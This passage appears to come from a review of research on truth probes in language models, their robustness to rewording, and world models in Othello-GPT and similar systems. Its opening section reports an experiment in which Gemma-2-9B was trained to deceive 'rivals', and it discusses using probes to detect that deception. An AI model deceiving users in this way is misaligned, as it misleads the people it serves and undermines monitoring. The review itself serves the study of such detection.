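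The main test used Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, after reward-based training on this task. The model answered falsely in every conversation with a rival. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on conversations with both had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be decoded from them. The first probe's AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

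The true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, so no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role could recover it. The activations must therefore contain information beyond these two variables, and the probe trained on both groups is not just the other probe with its sign reversed.

A probe trained on ambiguous labels does not necessarily reverse. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and in those conversations the probes trained on allies predicted the truth with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu compares the problem to negation. Bürger and colleagues showed that a direction learned from only affirmative statements mixes truth with a feature that depends on the wording.

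The paper does not claim that ambiguous labels explain the low scores in earlier studies, and it lists several limits:

- The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt and not anything the model worked out.
- The main experiments use one artificial game with answers of a single token.
- The probe trained on both groups had about twice as many examples, 700 compared with roughly 350, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement.
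- Training it requires labelled examples of deception, which people monitoring a model may not have.

A variant of the game partly addresses the first limit by giving the lengths of two queues in the prompt, along with a rule for deriving the bit from them. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe trained on both groups stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence that the probe was not simply reading a word from the prompt. But no model in this variant deceived rivals reliably, so the main result remains untested for facts that a model must infer.

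### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers who compare models or prompts can train a new probe for each one, or train one probe and apply it unchanged to all of them. With separate probes, a difference in results may come from the activations or from the probes. Jayabahu compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same weights with 14 versions of the instruction to mislead rivals. All the probes were trained only on conversations with allies.

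In conversations with rivals, a single frozen probe had an AUROC for the truth between 0.875 and 1.000, depending on the prompt. Probes refitted for each prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which alone would suggest that some prompts reverse the model's representation of the truth. For the prompt with the largest gap, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, so perfect accuracy on data like the training set did not determine how either probe would perform on other data.

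Refitting a probe can be better than freezing it. A frozen probe trained on the game with a stated bit fell to an AUROC of 0.282 in the variant where the model has to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results before attributing a difference to the model.

### Steering along truth directions

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B uses its truth direction by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations, a method known as steering. Marks and Tegmark report that they could use steering to make LLaMA-2 models treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

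A change in output could also mean that steering disturbs the model in general. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore measured how much more steering affected the correct word than a random word of the same length, relative to the remaining variation in the data. Over 48 combinations of model and dataset, the effect was 0.44 for their own probe's "true" direction, 0.41 for a probe by Bürger and colleagues, and 0.16 for the difference in means. Bürger and colleagues' probe steered almost as well as the new one, although it classified statements less accurately and transferred less well in the same study.

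Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log ratio by 0.05 on average, which makes the ratio about 5% larger. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, and the direction for sycophantic lying lowered it further.

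Both effects are small, and steering had almost no effect on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The questions were all factual, which gives an advantage to the directions learned from factual statements. One explanation the researchers offer is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the output. If so, the general direction could be useful for monitoring a model but not for correcting it.

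In Jayabahu's game, the direction that best revealed the truth also had little influence on the answers. Steering the reward-trained Gemma model along it made at most 2 in 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a Gemma model that had only been instructed to deceive, steering along it moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% when the bit was 1. Steering along the direction learned from allies alone moved that share between 16% and 93%. But each test added the same amount to the activations in every conversation, so a direction that favoured the answer "1" would have had the same effect.

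## Rewording experiments: whether the internal separation of true and false survives

A truth probe may fail on reworded statements for two reasons. The rewording may have moved true and false statements to another part of the activation space, where they are still separate but the probe's original direction no longer divides them. Or it may have mixed them together, so that no direction would separate them.

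Jayabahu's comparison of frozen and refitted probes suggests a way to tell whether rewording weakens the separation or only changes its direction. If a frozen probe still works on reworded statements, the separation has survived along the same direction. If it fails, researchers can refit it on reworded statements to look for a new direction. If the refitted probe also fails, this is better evidence than the first failure alone that the activations separate true from false less well.

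### Probes refitted on altered statements

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) refitted their probes for this reason. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma-3 families. Their four datasets were Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA's science questions. They turned each question into a statement by joining it to one of its candidate answers.

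They then altered the statements in five ways:

- Typos changed, added or removed one to five characters at random.
- Punctuation noise put a stray symbol after every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters.
- Inverted word order imitated the speech of the *Star Wars* character Yoda.
- Machine translation put the statements into French or Spanish.
- Negation reversed the truth of each statement, and the researchers reversed its label to match.

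For each altered version, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the activations at the last token, and tested both on held-out statements with the same alteration. They also measured P(True), which comes from the model's output and needs no probe.

### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity

To put such different alterations on one scale, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N,

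$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.025, their product is 0.0001, its fourth root is 0.1, and the perplexity is 10. Text like the model's training data should be easier to predict, so high perplexity suggests that a text is unlike that data.

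The OLMo models' training corpus, Dolma, is public, so Haller and colleagues could count how often each six-token sequence in the statements occurs in it. Across versions of the simple statements, those with higher average counts tended to have lower perplexity. The correlation between the logarithm of the average count and perplexity was −0.69, which accounts for only about half of the variation. When they measured familiarity by these counts instead of perplexity, AUROC was again lower for less familiar text.

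The researchers summarise robustness by the slope of a straight line relating AUROC to perplexity. A steeper negative slope means that separation declines faster as text becomes less familiar. They call these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor cannot be below −1, and some of theirs are as low as −5.30. They must therefore have used a different scaling, so comparisons are safest within one model and dataset, where the perplexities are the same.

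### How quickly the separation declines

All three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the unaltered simple statements. AUROC fell for all three as perplexity rose, and it also fell on the other datasets. The table gives the slopes on the simple statements for three sizes of Llama model.

| Model | Neural-network probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
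| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |

The activation probes declined much faster for the 70-billion-parameter model, while P(True) declined more slowly. A larger model usually predicts altered text better, which could make its slope steeper without any extra loss of separation. If AUROC falls by 0.2 in two models, but perplexity rises by 40 in one and 20 in the other, the slope is twice as steep for the second.

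Haller and colleagues describe the decline as consistent across model families, but it was slight or absent in Gemma-3 4B. With the neural-network probe, the model's slopes were between −0.10 and 0.29 on the four datasets, and none was clearly different from zero. A flat slope can also mean that a method never separated true from false. The researchers left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of sizes because its AUROC was only 0.59 on unaltered statements.

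The researchers also tested whether a model's representations are more robust on questions it can answer. On the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, AUROC was higher but declined more steeply, with a slope of −0.67 for both the neural-network probe and P(True), compared with −0.53 and −0.59 on all questions. The researchers selected these questions by the model's answers to the original versions, so it may not have been able to answer the altered ones.

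Elsewhere the paper gives a slope of −1.76 for the same model and probe on MMLU, from a comparison between datasets that used only 11 of MMLU's 57 topics. Those 11 include three of the four topics with the steepest individual slopes, all three in high-school history, which may explain part of the difference.

Two alterations did not fit the general pattern. Negation barely changed perplexity or the AUROC of the activation probes, although it lowered the AUROC of P(True). The earlier failures on negated sentences therefore occurred because the probes were trained without such sentences, not because the activations no longer separated true statements from false ones. Translation reduced AUROC sharply without measurably raising perplexity.

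The translation result suggests that perplexity can be misleading. A French word may take several tokens, and once a model has read the first, the rest are often easy to predict, so perplexity per token can stay low even in a language the model handles less well. Long passages can also lower perplexity, because they give the model more context for predicting later tokens. Haller and colleagues found that topics with low initial perplexity were not more robust, and suggest that more training text might therefore do little to improve robustness. But the history topics that declined fastest have very long questions, so their low perplexity may reflect length more than coverage in the training data.

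### From weaker separation to "brittle knowledge"

Haller and colleagues conclude that language models learn shallow knowledge that depends on familiar wording, and that this probably helps explain why trivial edits change the models' test scores. Their conclusion holds only if the altered statements keep their original meaning and the probes detect whatever separation remains between true and false statements.

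Random typos can change a statement's meaning. Changing one character in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" can make it false while it is still labelled true. If this happened to 20% of the true statements, even a perfect detector of truth would have an AUROC of only 0.90, because a fifth of the statements labelled true would score no higher than the false ones. Dense punctuation can also make a statement so hard to read that a model fails on it, though the model may still represent the fact correctly. The researchers acknowledge that their alterations are artificial and write that natural paraphrases would make a better test but are hard to generate reliably.

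The probes may also have read the wrong layer or token. They used only the last token, at the layer that worked best on the unaltered statements. A model might need more layers to interpret misspelled words, and inverted word order can move the decisive word elsewhere in the sentence.

The 70-billion-parameter model gives some evidence for this explanation. On all four datasets, its P(True) declined more slowly than either activation probe, and on the simple statements its slope was about a quarter of the neural-network probe's. The model computes P(True) from its own activations, so any separation in P(True) must be available somewhere inside the network. The prompt for P(True) included six worked examples, which may have helped the model interpret the altered text, but the fall in the probes' AUROC still overstates how much information this model lost. In the 8-billion-parameter model,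 P(True) declined faster than the probes on the simple statements, so its output did not reflect some of the separation that the probes could still find.

Refitting avoids the problem of an outdated direction but makes the result depend on how well a classifier learns from a limited set of examples. Activations from the 70-billion-parameter model have about twice as many coordinates as those from the 8-billion one, which makes overfitting easier. The larger model's neural-network probe also declined faster than its linear probe, although both used the same kind of activations. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four types of probe on unaltered statements and also found that neural networks were less accurate than linear classifiers.

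The results therefore support only the claim that, in most of the models, the activations at the end of a statement separate true from false less well when the text is distorted or translated. This is a narrower claim than "brittle knowledge".

### Medical questions in four styles

In September 2026, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto used more natural rewording in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 medical exam questions from MedQA and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a doctor's abbreviated notes and casual internet language. Using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers trained linear probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested the frozen probes on the other 100.

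On new textbook questions, the average AUROC was 0.775. The table shows how much it fell under different changes.

| Change | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialties absent from the training set | 0.03 |
| The three other writing styles | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, an Indian exam | 0.21 |

The doctor's notes and the casual versions had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the brittleness reported by Haller and colleagues does not extend to broad changes of style. They call the result "largely robust", which is somewhat generous because the probes started only 0.275 above chance and a fall of 0.10 removed about a third of that margin. The styles with higher perplexity also had larger falls, as Haller and colleagues would predict.

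Training the probe on a mixture of all four styles recovered an average of 0.06 on the three other styles, nearly two thirds of the loss, and lowered the score on textbook questions by at most 0.03. Most of the loss therefore came from the probe's narrow training, not from the model's activations. The rest could reflect weaker separation of true and false or too few examples.

The researchers used the test questions to choose the best layer for each style, which makes the results look somewhat better. When they chose the layer in other ways, the fall was between 0.08 and 0.16. The result also held when Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the questions. On 84 questions posted online by members of the public, the two larger models had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.68, but the two smaller ones had only 0.61 and 0.54.

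The probes still tended to classify correct sentences as false when they contained an explicit negative. On MedMCQA, they also lost about three quarters of their advantage over chance. Rewriting 100 of its questions in MedQA's format left the AUROC unchanged at 0.56. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, but they did not test this directly.

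After rewording, a probe can still rank correct answers above incorrect ones even when its scores become unreliable as probabilities. The average ECE of the raw scores was 0.34, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.14. For one model, the best threshold for calling an answer correct ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles. A threshold chosen on textbook questions could therefore reject nearly every correct answer in another style, even if the AUROC had barely changed.

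The probes were also no better than asking the larger models directly. P(True) had about the same AUROC as the probes in the two larger models, and it fell by an average of 0.06 when the style changed, a smaller drop than the probes had.

### Other paraphrase tests

Two further tests of frozen probes from 2026 had opposite results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a probe to detect correct answers in their original wording, then tested it on new questions whose answers began with phrases such as "To be precise". The AUROC was 0.926, a fall of about 7%. This test is easy because the added phrases leave the words of the answer unchanged.

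*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. An "honesty direction" fitted to the original TruthfulQA questions had an AUROC close to 1, but on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models. Replacing a few words lowered it about as much as restructuring the sentence or translating it into another language and back. This suggests that the direction depended on the exact questions, perhaps because of the fine-tuning, since milder changes would be expected to do less harm if separation faded gradually as wording became less familiar. Because the direction was not refitted to the paraphrases, the result does not show that the activations had stopped separating true from false answers.

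Probes may be fragile because they classify statements by their words alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this on Marks and Tegmark's datasets with a classifier that uses only short sequences of words, without a language model. The classifier scored close to chance on most of the datasets. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, whereas the published probes on LLaMA-2-13B and 70B both scored 0.97.

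On some transfers, the probes scored much closer to the word classifier. After training on "larger than" statements, the word classifier scored 0.00 on "smaller than" statements, because reversing the comparison reverses which order of numbers makes a statement true. The 13B probe scored 0.07 and the 70B probe 0.55. Wording alone therefore cannot explain the successful transfers, but this doesn't conflict with Haller and colleagues' claim, because a model may represent truth as something beyond the words and still need familiar wording to do so.

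### Changing the definition of "not true"

A probe's boundary can also move when the statements and activations stay the same and only the labels change. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this on 16 open models. They used Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, some of which concern invented things, and added statements from fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, in the Pacific Ocean. Bikini Bottom probably appears in a model's training text, but an invented city such as Norminsk probably doesn't.

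They first trained Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe to separate true statements from false, invented and fictional statements, and from random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations. They then moved one of these groups into the "true" class, retrained the probe, and counted the true statements that it had accepted before but now rejected. Each table cell gives these losses as a percentage of all true test statements, first for Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe and then for a difference-in-means probe.

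| Group newly counted as true | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | 2.1% / 0.5% | 4.5% / 3.0% | 32.7% / 2.3% |
| Fictional statements | 0.4% / 23.8% | 0.6% / 46.7% | 4.1% / 16.8% |
| Random vectors | 1.8% / 1.2% | 0.9% / 7.6% | 2.6% / 4.9% |

With the main probe, invented statements moved the boundary most in every domain. For word meanings, the probe stopped accepting 47% of the true statements it had accepted before. For cities, the effect was barely larger than that of random vectors. Dies and colleagues conclude that stability depends on how familiar the content is to the model.

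Differences in group size may explain some of the pattern. Invented statements made up 59% of the enlarged "true" class for word meanings, but 39% for cities and 25% for medicines. Group size cannot explain all of it, because the medical data had 1,000 invented and 804 fictional statements, yet the invented ones caused about seven times as much loss.

The difference-in-means probe reversed the order, and fictional statements caused by far the largest losses. Dies and colleagues blame the probe, which they consider less suitable for measuring stability. Both results are consistent with the same arrangement of the activations. In most of the models, invented statements lie close to true and false ones, while fictional statements lie further away. The main probe depends mostly on cases near the boundary, so nearby invented statements affect it more. Distant points move an average more, so adding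 fictional statements to the "true" class shifts its mean a long way. The activations are identical in both cases, so these losses measure how a particular probe responds to new labels, not a change in what the model represents.

Dies and colleagues also put the changed definitions into prompts and asked the models directly which statements were true. Invented statements again caused the largest losses, at 36.3% of true statements for cities, 27.1% for medicines and 21.4% for word meanings, compared with 26.1%, 24.6% and 18.4% for fictional statements. The losses from invented statements were only about 1.1 to 1.4 times those from fictional ones, compared with about 5 to 8 times for the main probe. Unlike relabelling, a new prompt changes the model's activations, so these losses reflect a change in the model's own responses.

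## Experiments in artificial worlds where the truth is known

Experiments on real statements depend on human labels, and researchers seldom know what a model's training text contained about each fact. In an artificial world, a program generates all the training data, so researchers know both the truth and what the model was trained on. For example, a program that plays random games can record the position after every move, while the model receives only the moves. Researchers can then measure separately how well the model predicts the next move and how closely its activations or behaviour follow the true position. A world model is an internal version of the world's state, together with the rules by which that state changes.

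### Decoding and editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the model received no description of the board or the rules.

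Training on 20 million games of random legal moves reduced the share of the model's top predictions that were illegal from 93% to 0.01%. To check that the model had not simply memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. This copy's error rate on sequences absent from its training data was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% on a network with random weights. Probes that were small neural networks misclassified only 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with 26% for random weights. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a neural-network probe might work out the board on its own rather than read it from the activations.

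Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. They found that a linear probe can accurately decode whether each square is "mine", "theirs" or "empty", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. Suppose the activations contain a number that is 1 if a square belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Because 1 means black on black's turns and white on white's turns, a linear probe with fixed weights cannot use this number to identify black discs.

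Some of a probe's accuracy may come from the moves alone, since one can often guess a square's colour from who played there. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compared the probes with summaries that record who played on each square and when, without simulating flips. The evidence for a world model was strongest with the relative labels.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the decoded board. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc on one square as black instead of white. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also use unedited information. The predicted moves shifted towards those that are legal on the edited board. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports nearly perfect control of the predictions with simpler edits along the directions of linear probes. Steering along truth directions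 in language models has often had much weaker effects.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the result from one small network to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports that all seven learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello.

### A world model or many local rules

Decoding the board from the activations shows that they contain it, but not how the model computes it. A person would replay the game move by move, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers to process up to 60 moves. The 2024 interim analysis *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* found evidence that the model uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if the opponent has just played on A4 and already holds C4, a disc on B4 now belongs to the opponent. A reader suggested in the comments that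 such a collection of rules may be close to the best this architecture can do.

The two descriptions are compatible. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) allows for a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour, with brittle rules explaining the rest. These local rules can work in nearly all ordinary positions but fail under distribution shift, when the positions are unusual.

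In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for such failures in chess. They trained 24 models on lists of moves and had each play against opponents that made only legal moves. The table shows how often one model, trained on 10 million random games, replied with an illegal move.

| How the opponent chose its moves | Games with an illegal reply |
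|---|---|
| The legal move the model considered most likely | 17% |
| At random | 67% |
| To maximise the model's probability of an illegal reply | 97% |
| To make the decoded board as wrong as possible | 54% |

None of the 24 models always replied legally. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of them, and the last row supports this, since trying to make the decoded board wrong worked less well than playing at random. But they decoded the board only from the last layer, which may be a poor layer to use. In Othello-GPT, the neural-network probe's error rose from 1.7% at the seventh layer to 4.6% at the eighth.

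Other evidence suggests that networks can do more than apply local rules. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports that the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents future moves internally, and that its choice of move depends on them in some positions. Leela receives the board as input, so this is evidence of looking ahead, not of reconstructing a hidden state.

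### Two tests from automata theory

A model can predict legal moves without tracking the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven predicts a legal move in over 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

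Their own tests apply to any finite automaton, a system with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different states of a minimal automaton (one with no redundant states) allow different continuations, although the difference may appear only after many steps. This leads to two tests:

- Compression: after two sequences that lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations.
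- Distinction: after two sequences that lead to different states, the model should accept different continuations, and they should be the right ones.

A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. Distinction is scored by recall and precision. Some continuations really separate two states, and recall is the share of these that the model also treats as separating them. Precision is the share of the continuations the model treats as separating the two states that really do.

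Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to taxi routes in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location decoded by a probe | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
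|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model also found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. All three models look excellent by the usual measures but did badly on compression.

The compression test is strict because the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and scored the pair 0 if any of them failed. If failures were independent, a score of 0.50 would mean that only about 2.3% of continuations failed. The random-walk model scored 1.00 when continuations were a single turn long.

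### The reconstructed map and the effect of detours

To show what the errors look like, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their algorithm uses real streets where it can and adds a false one only when a route cannot otherwise continue. The map contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have to pass over their neighbours. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one.

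They also forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with random legal ones. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-path model's routes were valid. Replacing 1% of turns lowered this to 69%, and replacing 10% lowered it to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced, and 74% when three quarters were.

Not every model fails these tests. The original Othello-GPT, trained on random games, scored at least 0.98 on all three measures, and nearly all its games stayed valid under detours. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5% of its games stayed valid when 10% of its moves were replaced.

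### A map that the model sometimes misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model and concluded that it does contain a faithful map. They could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also inserted the activation pattern for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93%. Editing the encoded position changed the model's next turn, so the model uses the encoded position.

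In their account, the model makes illegal turns because it loses track of the taxi's position. It stores about 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become more active than the correct one. This happens mainly when the taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination. Such situations are very rare in the training routes, which start about 9 turns from the destination. The routes used for the reconstructed map start a median of 32 turns away, and 8.5% of them contained an illegal turn. Strengthening the true signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

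Beckmann and colleagues also dispute what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including 94 that failed the test, both routes decoded to the correct intersection. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score can therefore result from a difficult remaining journey rather than confusion about the current position.

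The disagreement is partly about definitions. Vafa and colleagues require a model's outputs to fit a single consistent map, while Beckmann and colleagues look for a map inside the model that guides its turns. Beckmann and colleagues' finding matters for repair, because fixing a model with a good map may only require improving how it tracks its position. But the finding concerns the most robust of the three taxi models, and does not show that the shortest-path model, which failed after far fewer detours, has such a map.

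### How an inductive-bias probe works

A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others from limited data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a foundation model's inductive bias matches a proposed world model. They fine-tune the foundation model on many small artificial tasks and examine its predictions on new inputs. They call this method an inductive-bias probe, although it does not read activations.

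For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on 100 sequences of moves with the labels of the resulting boards. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If two orders of moves lead to the same board, a model that generalises from the board should give both the same prediction every time. If they lead to different boards, its predictions should agree only by chance. With ŷ for the predictions on two inputs i and j, the two measures are

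$$R = P(\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_j \mid \text{same board}), \qquad D = P(\hat{y}_i \ne \hat{y}_j \mid \text{different boards}),$$

both rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello brought no improvement by this measure.

Yet the same training helped in a separate test, in which the researchers trained both transformers to report which colour had more discs. The one with Othello training was 96% accurate and the other 75%. The low scores therefore do not mean that the model had learned nothing about the board. It scored low partly because it tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. Its D score was 0.46 for such boards and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar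 grouping in the taxi model, where intersections that allow the same turns have similar activation patterns.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong force law

Vafa and colleagues' main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then used the inductive-bias probe to compare the transformer's generalisations with those of an oracle, a simple model given the true masses, relative positions and velocities. The comparison works like a reliability diagram, with points on the diagonal if the model generalises as the oracle does, but the transformer's points were far from the diagonal.

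They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force between each planet and its sun, which follows Newton's law,

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. To see which law the predictions obeyed, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong, and three did not include the distance at all. Predictions from the oracle gave the correct law every time.

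The researchers supplied two correct force values from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. This largely answers the objection that the transformer had no way to know m₂ because one can infer almost nothing about a planet's mass from its orbit. The five formulas are weaker evidence for the paper's suggestion that the model applies five different laws. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions are simply inaccurate, and that formula may differ from sample to sample.

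### Ellipses instead of forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only partly, and the best linear fit from its token vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86. Without accurate distances, the model could hardly compute the force.

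Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as numbers and added noise during training to make it robust to its own errors. This model predicted orbits better than the versions with bins, but its internal representations depended on how many past positions it could use.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
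| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the model seems to fit an ellipse to the past and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. With only two, it needs the force. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration. The two positions supply everything except the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

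The version that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately over long periods than the force-based version, although the force-based version gave the deeper physical description. The ellipse would probably fail if something disturbed the orbit, such as a passing star, and Richens and Everitt's theorem links robustness under such interventions to having a causal model. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based version would generalise further. Their data was also simpler, with one planet and the same gravitational constant throughout.

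### Small models or narrow data

These failures could also reflect the limits of small models. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers greatly improved results on the taxi task, while widening them barely helped. But size alone does not explain the differences between the taxi models. The model trained on altered shortest paths had 1.5 billion parameters, the same as the random-walk model, and 31 million training routes. It did no better overall than the shortest-path model, which had 89 million parameters and 2.9 million training routes.

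Narrow data is a better explanation. Shortest paths rarely include a wrong turn, so a model trained on them sees few examples of recovering from one. Othello shows the same contrast between random and purposeful play, although there were also about 180 times as many random games. The chess results are less clear. When the opponent played at random, a model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 11% of games, compared with 67% for the model trained on random games. However, a model that plays well may win before unusual positions arise, so these results do not show which model learned the rules better.

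Changing the training objective also helps. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models trained on shortest-path data with a different objective are more robust to detours. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained models on the Rubik's Cube to predict the state of the cube as well as the next move. The state became easier to decode, and later reinforcement learning improved the models more, especially on harder positions. Their method requires the true state as a training label, which ordinary text does not provide.

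### What carries over to large language models

Othello-GPT shows that training on sequences alone can produce an internal state that tracks hidden facts and affects the model's predictions. The conditions were favourable because the legal moves always depend on the board and every training game obeyed the rules. Ordinary text, however, contains widely repeated errors, so these experiments do not test whether a language model distinguishes truth from common error.

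The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work to support the view that language models build world models and in some sense understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses his argument and accepts that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, but argues that this does not show an ability to form new representations in other domains.

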